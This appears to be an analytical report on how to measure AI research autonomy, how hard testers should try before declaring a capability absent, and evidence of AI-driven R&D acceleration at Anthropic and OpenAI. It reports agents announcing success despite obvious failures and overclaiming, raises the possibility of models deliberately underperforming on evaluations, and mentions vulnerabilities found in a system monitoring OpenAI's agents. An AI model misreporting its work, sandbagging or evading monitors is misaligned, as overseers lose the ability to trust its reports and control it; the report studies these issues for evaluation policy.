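Google's ScientistTwo gets its problem from a human expert, and people picked The AI Scientist's workshop papers from a much larger set. Whether either system worked autonomously depends on which kinds of help are allowed, and researchers disagree about that. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced the mathematics in one paper "without any human intervention", although the research team had set the problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet.

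A government that made a completed research cycle a trigger would face the same disagreement. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could argue that a run wasn't autonomous because an employee had approved some chip time, while one that wanted publicity could claim full automation for a run that its staff had rescued three times.

### Seven kinds of help

One way to sort human contributions is to ask whether a competent human researcher in the same job would have received the same help. If so, it is ordinary supervision. If the helper made a judgement that researchers normally make for themselves, the help replaced research skill. Most kinds of help can be either, as examples from the data-mixture trial show:

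| Human contribution | As ordinary supervision | As a replacement for research skill |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A manager asks whether more code improves reasoning | A person tries several questions and keeps one the agent can handle |
| Supplying code or data | The agent gets access to the codebase and the usual datasets | A person writes the part of the code that the agent got wrong |
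| Approving spending | A manager reads the agent's case for a larger run and signs it off | The manager has to redo the analysis to find out whether the case is sound |
| Repairing breakdowns | A technician replaces a faulty chip | A person finds out why the program keeps repeating the same files |
| Stopping failing runs | Another team needs the chips more | A person notices that the scores are meaningless and the agent has not |
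| Judging results | A colleague comments on the finished report | A person discovers that the reported gain is noise |
| Choosing which output to show | The agent submits one report and a manager reads it | A person reads twenty reports and passes on the good one |

A person who stops runs, judges results or chooses what to show is usually supplying research skill in the agent's place, because a researcher has to be able to tell when an experiment has gone wrong. Approving spending is usually supervision, which human researchers also work under. In the invented cycle, the human team had to wait for a meeting before scaling up.

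The importance of who chose the question depends on the milestone. Junior researchers often work on somebody else's question, so an agent that does the same could still complete a research cycle, but it could not replace a research staff. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Fortune (2026) reports that, unlike the company's current AI research intern, the automated researcher it plans for 2028 would set its own questions and work with less supervision.

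### Four attempts, one accepted paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is unusually frank about the help its agents needed. Trehan and Chopra tested how far language models could get in turning an idea into a machine-learning paper with simple tools and little scaffolding. Six agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled the steps from idea to paper outline. Claude Code wrote the programs, ran the experiments and drafted the text.

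Three of the four attempts failed:

- One was about how AI players in a cooperative card game could coordinate with unfamiliar partners. The coding agent kept returning to an outdated version of the game software, and it wrote a cut-down prototype instead of the full method.
- Another combined a planning method with a model that predicts how its surroundings will change. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the agent switched to a simpler method. The test was also so easy that the new system and its comparison both got nearly perfect scores.
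- A third changed what such a predictive model learns to reconstruct. The agent accidentally trained it with rewards of zero, and the comparison system performed 95% below published results, so comparing the two would have been meaningless.

The successful project was about jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. The agents tested whether inconsistent answers could reveal such a prompt. The method mostly failed, and one of the agents turned the project into a study of why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions.

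Trehan and Chopra describe six types of failure that came up repeatedly:

1. The agents fell back on popular or outdated software from their training data, even when their instructions said otherwise.
2. When a method was hard to implement, they replaced it with something simpler.
3. They lost track of earlier decisions and settings.
4. They announced success despite obvious failures.
5. They lacked the unwritten know-how of the field.
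6. They designed experiments that could not answer the question, for example by using a single random starting point.

People contributed at nearly every stage. They started from more than 135 papers and settled on four ideas, asking the source papers' authors for advice on most of them. They picked the jailbreak project because it looked easiest for the agents to finish. They ended most of the failed experiments themselves, so the agent that was supposed to decide what to do after a failure rarely ran. In the successful project, they noticed degenerate output and statistically insignificant results that the agents had not flagged. They edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down its claims.

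Yet on the conference's disclosure form, Trehan and Chopra rated the experimental design, the execution and the writing as at least 95% AI. They said the only human contribution to running and analysing the experiments was providing access tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the manual checks they report elsewhere. The 95% may still be a fair estimate of the share of labour, but that share is a poor measure of how much an agent depended on people. Spotting a meaningless output might take someone ten minutes in a project that lasts for days, and it can still save the paper.

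The account doesn't show that the agents would have failed in every case where people stepped in. In two of the three failed projects, the agent that evaluated results correctly identified serious problems. The system might have recovered with more time, as it did in the jailbreak project, but people ended the experiments before anyone could find out. Four projects with models from 2025 are also weak evidence about how often agents fail now, although GPT-6 Astra's reports in *ResearchFlow-Eval* showed that agents still overclaim.

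### What the autonomy scales measure

Engineers have long graded automation in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has a well-known scale for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the user. Applied to the data-mixture trial, they would look like this:

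| Level | User's role | The data-mixture trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The researcher plans the trial and asks the agent for pieces of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the researcher can edit the agent's part or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the trial, asking for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a big step |
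| 5 | Observer | The researcher can read the logs and shut the agent down, but cannot steer it |

On this scale, Trehan and Chopra's system was at about Level 3 during the experiments, when people gave the agents further instructions, and at Level 2 during the writing, when they edited the text together.

The scale covers what happens during a run and leaves out what people do with the output. A person could let an agent run twenty times without interfering and publish only one of the results, and the agent would still be at Level 5. This probably explains why Feng and colleagues put The AI Scientist at their highest level, while *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. At that level, AI carries out much of the research, but people still verify the results and decide whether to accept them.

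The highest level on a scale of AI autonomy may still include human help. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, a person periodically reviews the work and corrects its course. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives its top grade for autonomy to agents that still need essential information from the user.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 that also accounts for how much the system decides for itself. At Level 3, the system chooses and runs experiments within a question and a set of options that people have fixed. At Level 4, it sets its own smaller questions within a broad field, and at Level 5 it identifies which problems are important. Completing the data-mixture cycle would take Level 3, while replacing a research staff would take at least Level 4 and probably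 Level 5. King wants autonomy reported separately from reliability, because a Level 5 system could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

A single level for a whole laboratory would hide large differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He and colleagues, 2026), nine people who had built a small language model rated the autonomy of AI in 11 parts of their work on a five-level scale. The team put running and monitoring experiments at Level 4, where AI works independently towards goals that people set, and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm at Level 2, where people specify the procedure. These ratings are the team's opinions about its own tools, but none of the nine people rated either design task above Level 3.

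Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy is also partly the developer's choice. A company can hold a very capable agent at Level 4 by making it ask for permission. They argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to succeed is about as risky as one that needs none. They propose measuring the least help an agent needs to do a task. A tester would first run the agent alone. If it failed, the tester would allow approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reached a set success rate.

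### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose an agent completes a research cycle in one run out of ten. The chance that twenty runs all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a person who runs the agent twenty times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show. An outsider who saw only that success could not tell this agent from one that nearly always succeeds. With two hundred runs, even an agent that succeeds once in a hundred would give the person an 87% chance. (These figures assume that the runs fail independently. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, extra runs help less.)

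Somebody also has to recognise the successful runs, and automated judges are often bad at this. If The AI Scientist's automated reviewer screened twenty runs, two of them good, as accurately as it screened ICLR papers, it would pass 83% of the good runs (about 1.7) and 52% of the 18 bad ones (about 9.4). Only 15% of the runs it passed would be good, compared with 10% before screening. A person who could reliably pick out the two good runs would contribute most of the research judgement.

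This objection does not apply if a program can reliably choose the best result. When the goal is faster code, for example, a computer can time all twenty versions and keep the fastest one that still gives correct answers. The choice requires no human skill, so it is fair to say that the whole system succeeds 88% of the time, at twenty times the cost of a single run. That cost is acceptable for small trials, but no laboratory could train twenty frontier models and keep the best.

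This works only if the metric exists before the runs start and measures what the laboratory cares about. Trehan and Chopra note that AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving algorithms, needs a human expert to define a clear metric in advance. People also wrote the scoring rule for Anthropic's project on weak supervision. If thousands of experiments share one metric, such as running time, writing that metric is a small human contribution to each, but for a new kind of question it can be most of the experimental design. Some questions have no such metric. When Aletheia worked through 700 open mathematical problems, AI did the first screening, but human experts judged which answers were correct and new.

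A good result on a noisy metric also needs a second test. In the data-mixture trial, a new mixture no better than the old one would have had nearly a one-in-ten chance of appearing at least 0.7 points better. If an agent tried twenty such mixtures, each with its own comparison runs, the chance that at least one would look that good would be more than 80%. Repeating the trial with the winning mixture would expose most of these flukes, and an agent could do that without help.

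### Possible rules for a trigger

The strictest rule would count a cycle only if nobody intervened between handing over the question and receiving the report. Inspectors could check this from logs, and a company whose agents met the standard would have little room to dispute it. OpenAI already reports a similar figure for shorter tasks. Its agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But a company could avoid the trigger indefinitely by requiring one human click per experiment. The rule could also be triggered too early, since it ignores the help people give before a run and the selection they do afterwards.

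A cap on human hours would make the single click irrelevant. The data-mixture cycle took people 20 hours, so a government might set the cap at two hours. Companies could report hours without revealing what the experiments were about. However, a cap counts ten minutes of paperwork the same as ten minutes of an expert rescuing the run, and a company could stay under it by counting only the runs that worked. If a person spends 15 minutes on each of twenty runs and two succeed, the company could report 15 minutes per cycle, when the true figure is five hours for two cycles, or two and a half hours each, which is over the cap.

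Regulators could count decisions instead of hours. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI in chemistry, suggests dividing the number of points where a person must approve something by the number of consequential decisions. If a cycle had 20 such decisions and people had to approve two, the rate would be 10%. A company could lower the rate by calling more decisions consequential. The formula also covers only mandatory approvals, so unplanned human interventions to rescue a run would not count.

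Under a parity rule, an agent could have as much help as a junior researcher gets with the same kind of experiment. A supervisor could give it a question, approve a large run and comment on the report, but could not regularly have to tell it that its results were meaningless, unless juniors needed this just as often. Parity comes closest to testing whether agents could take over the job, but it is the hardest of these rules to apply. Supervision varies between teams and few people record it, so a company that wanted to avoid the trigger could compare its agents with an unusually independent junior. Anthropic had similar trouble with its old threshold, which also used a junior researcher as the standard.

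Parity is still the best standard for an inspection, because it separates help that replaces research skill from ordinary supervision. Hours of human help work better for routine reports, as long as companies include failed runs and sort the hours by type of help. An inspector could then pick runs at random and compare them with recent work by several junior researchers at the same laboratory. If the company said that its approvals were essential, the inspector could have the agent repeat some low-risk experiments without them and see whether the results got worse.

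## How hard to try before concluding that a milestone has not been reached

An inspector who sees an agent fail to complete a research cycle learns much less than one who sees it succeed, because the failure may be due to a poor scaffold, a small budget or an old version of the model. Elicitation means removing such obstacles to get the best performance from a model. It has raised scores on well-known tests by ten points or more without any change to the model, so anyone who declares a milestone unmet should have to show how hard they tried to get the agent to reach it.

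### What a failure can rule out

A success needs checking too, since the agent may have cheated, remembered the answer or been lucky. Luck is fairly easy to deal with. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts.

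Ruling out an ability takes many more attempts than demonstrating it. If an agent fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. A rate that low can matter to a laboratory that runs thousands of agents and has a program to pick out the successes. A negative result also needs support from other evidence because a model may deliberately underperform, a possibility discussed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

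### Same model, different scaffold

Starace and colleagues ran three models on PaperBench in two scaffolds. In the second, they removed the agent's option to finish early and instructed it to work in small steps.

| Model | Simple scaffold | Scaffold that prevents early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change more than tripled o3-mini's score and cut Claude's by almost a quarter. Starace and colleagues think the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude would have outscored o1 again if the only change to the simple scaffold had been to remove the option to stop early, but they did not test this. As with CORE-Bench, the best scaffold depended on the model.

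AiScientist, which Chen and colleagues described in April 2026, shows how much a more elaborate scaffold can raise a model's score. A coordinating agent assigns work to specialist agents, and their shared files include failed attempts, so that an agent starting hours later can continue the work. Compared with the better of two older scaffolds, AiScientist raised the PaperBench score of Gemini-3-Flash from 20.6% to 30.5% and that of GLM-5 from 22.6% to 33.7%. With GLM-5, it cost about $12 a paper, compared with $55 for the scaffold that prevents early stopping.

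GLM-5 in AiScientist also beat GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold on 14 of the 20 papers. Chen and colleagues did not report a run of GPT-5.5 in AiScientist, so GPT-5.5's 29.5% on PaperBench is best read as a minimum for what the model can do.

Chen and colleagues also used MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past data-science competitions, and counted how often an agent's entry would have won a medal. AiScientist won medals in 81.8% of cases with both Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-5. The best rival systems won them in 77.3% of cases with Gemini-3-Flash and 65.2% with GLM-5. When they removed the shared files from AiScientist, its share with GLM-5 fell to 50%. The agents still submitted valid entries but improved them less in later rounds.

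Extra hours help only if the scaffold uses them. Giving o1 36 hours on PaperBench instead of 12 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On MLE-Bench Lite, Codex was well ahead in the first few hours and then levelled off, while AiScientist kept improving, so a tester who stopped after three hours would have picked the wrong scaffold. In one competition, on detecting insults, AiScientist ran 74 experiment cycles in 23 hours and improved on its best result 18 times.

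### Tokens, attempts and training

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger allowances than usual on five tests:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
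| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. None of the tests covers AI research, and the gains differ too much between tests to safely predict the gain on a new one. More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its work and try again, as it can with much of a laboratory's code.

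A low token limit is especially misleading for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week's work. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. The data-mixture cycle also involves 20 hours of human labour, so a test of it with a 5-million-token limit would probably show very little.

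The token limit also affects time horizons. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on its cybersecurity tasks, the leading models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the pace AISI had measured with the lower limit. Newer models gained more from the higher limit, so the trend over time was also about 60% steeper. A score under a low limit is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. A low limit is still useful because a common limit makes models easier to compare, and without one the models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

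A tester can also split the same number of tokens among several attempts. Making ten attempts instead of one, and counting a success in any of them, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse because each attempt was too short. The attempts were independent, so these results are weak evidence about teams of agents that share their findings, which is how companies increasingly use agents.

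Some elicitation gives the agent help it wouldn't have in real work. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 points when the tester told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when the tester didn't. Nobody could tell an agent whether it had drawn the right conclusion about a new data mixture, so a test of research should not give that feedback.

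Refusals can hide much of a model's ability, and further training can remove them. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical biology, but 90% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. The 90% is an upper bound, and the effect of refusals isn't always large. A version of Astra without the usual refusals scored 0.45 instead of 0.42 on one test of biological prediction, and 0.35 instead of 0.40 on another. Training a model specifically for research might improve its performance more, but outsiders usually can't do that without the company's help.

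### METR's rules for counting failures

METR (2024) published guidelines on when a failure should count against a model. The tester first gives the model basic training in following instructions and the best available scaffold and tools. The tester then fixes problems that appear on one set of tasks and measures the model on a separate set, so that the fixes aren't merely tailored to the test.

Failures with an easy, general fix do not count against the agent, even in the final measurement. These include software bugs, refusals, and giving up with plenty of budget left. The tester can repair the problem and continue, run the task again, or treat the attempt as a success. Poor reasoning and missing expertise do count, provided the tester has made a serious effort to overcome them beforehand. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. Having the agent check every step, for example, catches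 mistakes but may use up its tokens. The tester can either correct such problems during the final measurement or work on the most important ones in advance and let the rest count.

Some agents in the shadow evaluation stopped with much of their money unspent. Under these rules, evaluators would have had to give those agents another try before treating their papers as the best the models could do.

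METR also recommends having an outsider read the records of failed runs and having the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to prove them wrong. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Counting repaired failures as successes could exaggerate what an agent does unaided, so a tester should publish the score with and without the repairs.

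### How far a company can outspend a tester

A company can put far more effort into a problem it cares about than an outside tester can. Chen and colleagues gave AiScientist 24 hours per paper. If a company instead ran 1,000 agents on one question for four days, that would be 96,000 agent-hours, 4,000 times what a single agent gets in a day. The extra agents would help most if a program could check their answers, which isn't possible for many research questions. Even so, a tester who saw one agent fail after a day could not say what the company's 1,000 agents would achieve.

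Effort also varies between tests within one company. To assess Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI let it use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of a web browser that lacked some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break the official release. In one of the tests behind its below-High rating for self-improvement, Astra had one chip and five hours to improve a small language model. OpenAI had cut the time from ten hours.

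Another of those tests used 41 real bugs that had come up in OpenAI's research and had taken experienced staff hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78%, short of the level OpenAI associates with High. The negative rating may well be right, but OpenAI calls its evaluations a "lower bound" on what the model can do and, as with GPT-5.5, reports no outside test of self-improvement.

### A standard for a negative finding

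A company that says its agents cannot yet carry out a research cycle should have to provide six things:

1. **A stated budget.** This covers tokens, chips, hours, the number of agents and the number of attempts, and should be at least what the company would spend on a project of that kind.
2. **A curve of score against spending.** One score can't show whether the agent had reached its limit or had run out of money.
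3. **The best known scaffold.** The tester should try several, including the company's own, and report them all.
4. **The newest internal model.** AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of its simulated cyberattacks.
5. **A margin for later improvements.** Somebody will probably find a better scaffold after the test.
6. **An expiry date.** The finding should lapse after a few months, or sooner if the company starts using a clearly better model or scaffold.

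McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast an agent's score is still rising when it reaches the end of its token budget. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget and divide by log₁₀(2), about 0.3. The result is the number of points the agent would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the trend continued. Suppose an agent completes 22% of research cycles with 150 million tokens and 24% with 300 million. Dividing the 2-point gain by log₁₀(2) gives about 6.6 points, so 3 billion tokens would take the agent to about 31% and 30 billion to about 37%. If the milestone is 50%, the tester has a decent argument that more tokens alone won't reach it soon. If the score had instead risen from 22% to 32%, the same calculation would put the agent at about 65% with 3 billion tokens, and the tester could not rule the milestone out.

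The longer a finding that a milestone has not been reached stays valid, the wider the margin it needs. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months. If a trigger is set at 167 hours, a six-month finding would require a measured horizon below about 53 hours. Allowing another factor of two for better elicitation lowers that limit to 26 hours. The best public models have already reached 27 hours, so they could not receive a six-month finding, but they could receive a three-month one, for which the limit would be about 47 hours. The factor of two is a guess, and it could be far too small for a test with a tight token limit. METR has published research meant to help set such margins.

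A government could allow three verdicts on a milestone: reached, not reached and unresolved. An unresolved case might lead to an inspection of the company's real experiments, while stronger measures would wait for positive evidence. If companies instead had to prove that a model fell short of the milestone or automatically face the full response, they could fairly object that a strict standard would make every model look dangerous, because nobody can prove they tried everything.

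### What the testing costs and who should pay

Running PaperBench once with o1 in 2025 cost about $8,000 in model fees, plus about $1,300 for grading. By 2026, AiScientist could attempt all 20 papers with GLM-5 for about $244, and grading cost $832. At those prices, a tester can afford to repeat the whole test at several budgets and plot how the score changes with spending.

Testing real laboratory experiments would cost much more. If 300 attempts at a small research cycle all fail, that is enough to rule out a 1% success rate. Using invented but plausible figures, if each attempt takes 300 million tokens at $1 per million and 64 chips for seven hours at $3 per chip per hour, the 300 attempts would cost $90,000 for tokens and about $400,000 for chips. A frontier laboratory could easily afford this, but most academic groups could not.

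Testers can save money by starting with cheap attempts and stopping as soon as they have confirmed a success. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. The highest scores are the most expensive to reach. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so each gain of that size cost twice as much as the one before. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but a government shouldn't rely on those predictions until somebody has checked them against full-budget runs on research tasks.

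An agent that can do the work can still cost more than the staff. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI cost the same for the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. This figure would help a government distinguish an agent that can't do a research cycle from one that can but isn't yet worth using. The second case needs closer watching, because a fall in prices could make the agent worth using without any new model.

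The company should pay for the full test. It has the unrestricted model, the private codebase and the chips, and it benefits from a negative finding. But if it also chooses the tester, the tester has a reason not to test too hard. It would be safer for companies to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the testers, the tasks and the minimum budget. Taxpayers could then pay for a second team to try to overturn the result, which would cost less than the full test.

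## What has been observed inside the laboratories

Even the best-funded test only predicts how agents would do in a laboratory's real research, but at Anthropic and OpenAI agents already do a lot of that research. The public evidence about this work ranges from staff opinions, which are weak, to an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic by METR. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

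### Asking the staff

As agents came close to saturating its research tests, Anthropic relied more on its employees' opinions. In November 2025 it surveyed 18 heavy users of Claude Code about Claude Opus 4.5. None thought the model had reached AI R&D-4, the old junior-researcher threshold. But they estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three.

Anthropic used a similar survey in its Risk Report of February 2026, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, that conclusion depended mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".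 Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, up to 17% of the whole staff might have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could replace the researchers. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

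People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved since then and developers have more experience with them, so developers may now underestimate the help they get. But people's answers still depend heavily on the question. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for extra tasks they would not have bothered doing by hand.

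In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity among staff using Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. For it to be literally true, AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, for meetings and thinking as well as programming. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

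By the summer, a substantial number of engineers had come to think Claude might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months, Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition. METR's complaints about the earlier surveys apply to these answers too. The change since 2025 is probably more informative than the answers, because an employee who always exaggerates would have exaggerated in both years.

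### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to calculate from the figure how much a researcher's effective output had increased. The calculation assumes that research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and reading results, and that researchers used to spend half their time on each. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, research output is then the square root of the product of code and other work. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa got almost the same answer after changing the assumption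 about how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to one from 2024. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. On those figures, useful code grew to 2.7 times its earlier level, and the uplift is about 1.6. Some of the code is also written for products, such as Claude Code, rather than for research.

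Kwa has a good reply to the objection that AI writes longer code. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and eight times by the middle of 2026. AI-written code would have had to become far more verbose in six months to explain that rise. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's economists, found that by August agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence of the tools' effect than comparing one year's staff with another's. But the agents now produce more than people can follow, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their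 agents wrote. Companies that hand over more work to agents will therefore find it harder to say how much of it anyone has checked.

### Agents as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI

A finished piece of research is stronger evidence than an opinion or a count of lines of code. In Anthropic's August study, for example, agents did better than experienced researchers' ideas at reducing ten failures in small open models. One of these failures was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

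People had chosen the failures, such as sycophancy, and supplied the tests for detecting them. The equivalent in the data-mixture trial would be to give an agent a reasoning test that everyone already trusted and ask it to raise the score. The study is good evidence that agents can invent and test methods once people have defined success, but it is no evidence that they can find the next problem worth working on.

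In October 2025 Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI has since said that it has one. The word "intern" seems reasonable, since its agents still often need human help with tasks of more than a few hours.

But OpenAI also decides what counts as an intern, and no outsider appears to have published an assessment of how much its agents speed up its research. METR and Redwood Research carried out a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in 2026, but it concerned the system that monitors the company's agents, in which they found vulnerabilities.

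### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside study of a frontier laboratory's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed summary. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models and Anthropic did not offer them.

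METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimates that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

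That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR analysed the same scores in other ways, for instance with different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, it suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

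The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with progress at the same pace before and after. The scores of newer internal models don't fit that pattern. METR dated the models that Anthropic never released by when most employees could start using them. A government that watched only product launches would have had weaker evidence of the acceleration and would have received it later.

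### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

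METR could confidently rule out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had started increasing its training compute faster than before, but it could not rule out others. Factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more of them with AI.

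In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It is easy to confuse this number with the others in circulation, which measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey, November 2025 | Heavy users' view of their own productivity | 2 times (median) |
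| METR's survey of AI use | Respondents' view of the value of their work | 1.4–2 times (median) |
| Anthropic's code count, spring 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times |
| Kwa | A researcher's effective output | About 2.5 times |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Employees' view of their own speed | About 12 times |
| METR's assessment | Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | About 2 times |

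The last figure is the most relevant to a government worried about runaway acceleration, because the others could all be large without the models improving any faster. It is compatible with the 12, at least in principle, because staff can be many times faster at their own work while experiments still wait for chips and most ideas still fail.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but readers have to take its judgement on trust "much more than would be ideal". For example, Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR could not publish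 its reasons for crediting AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

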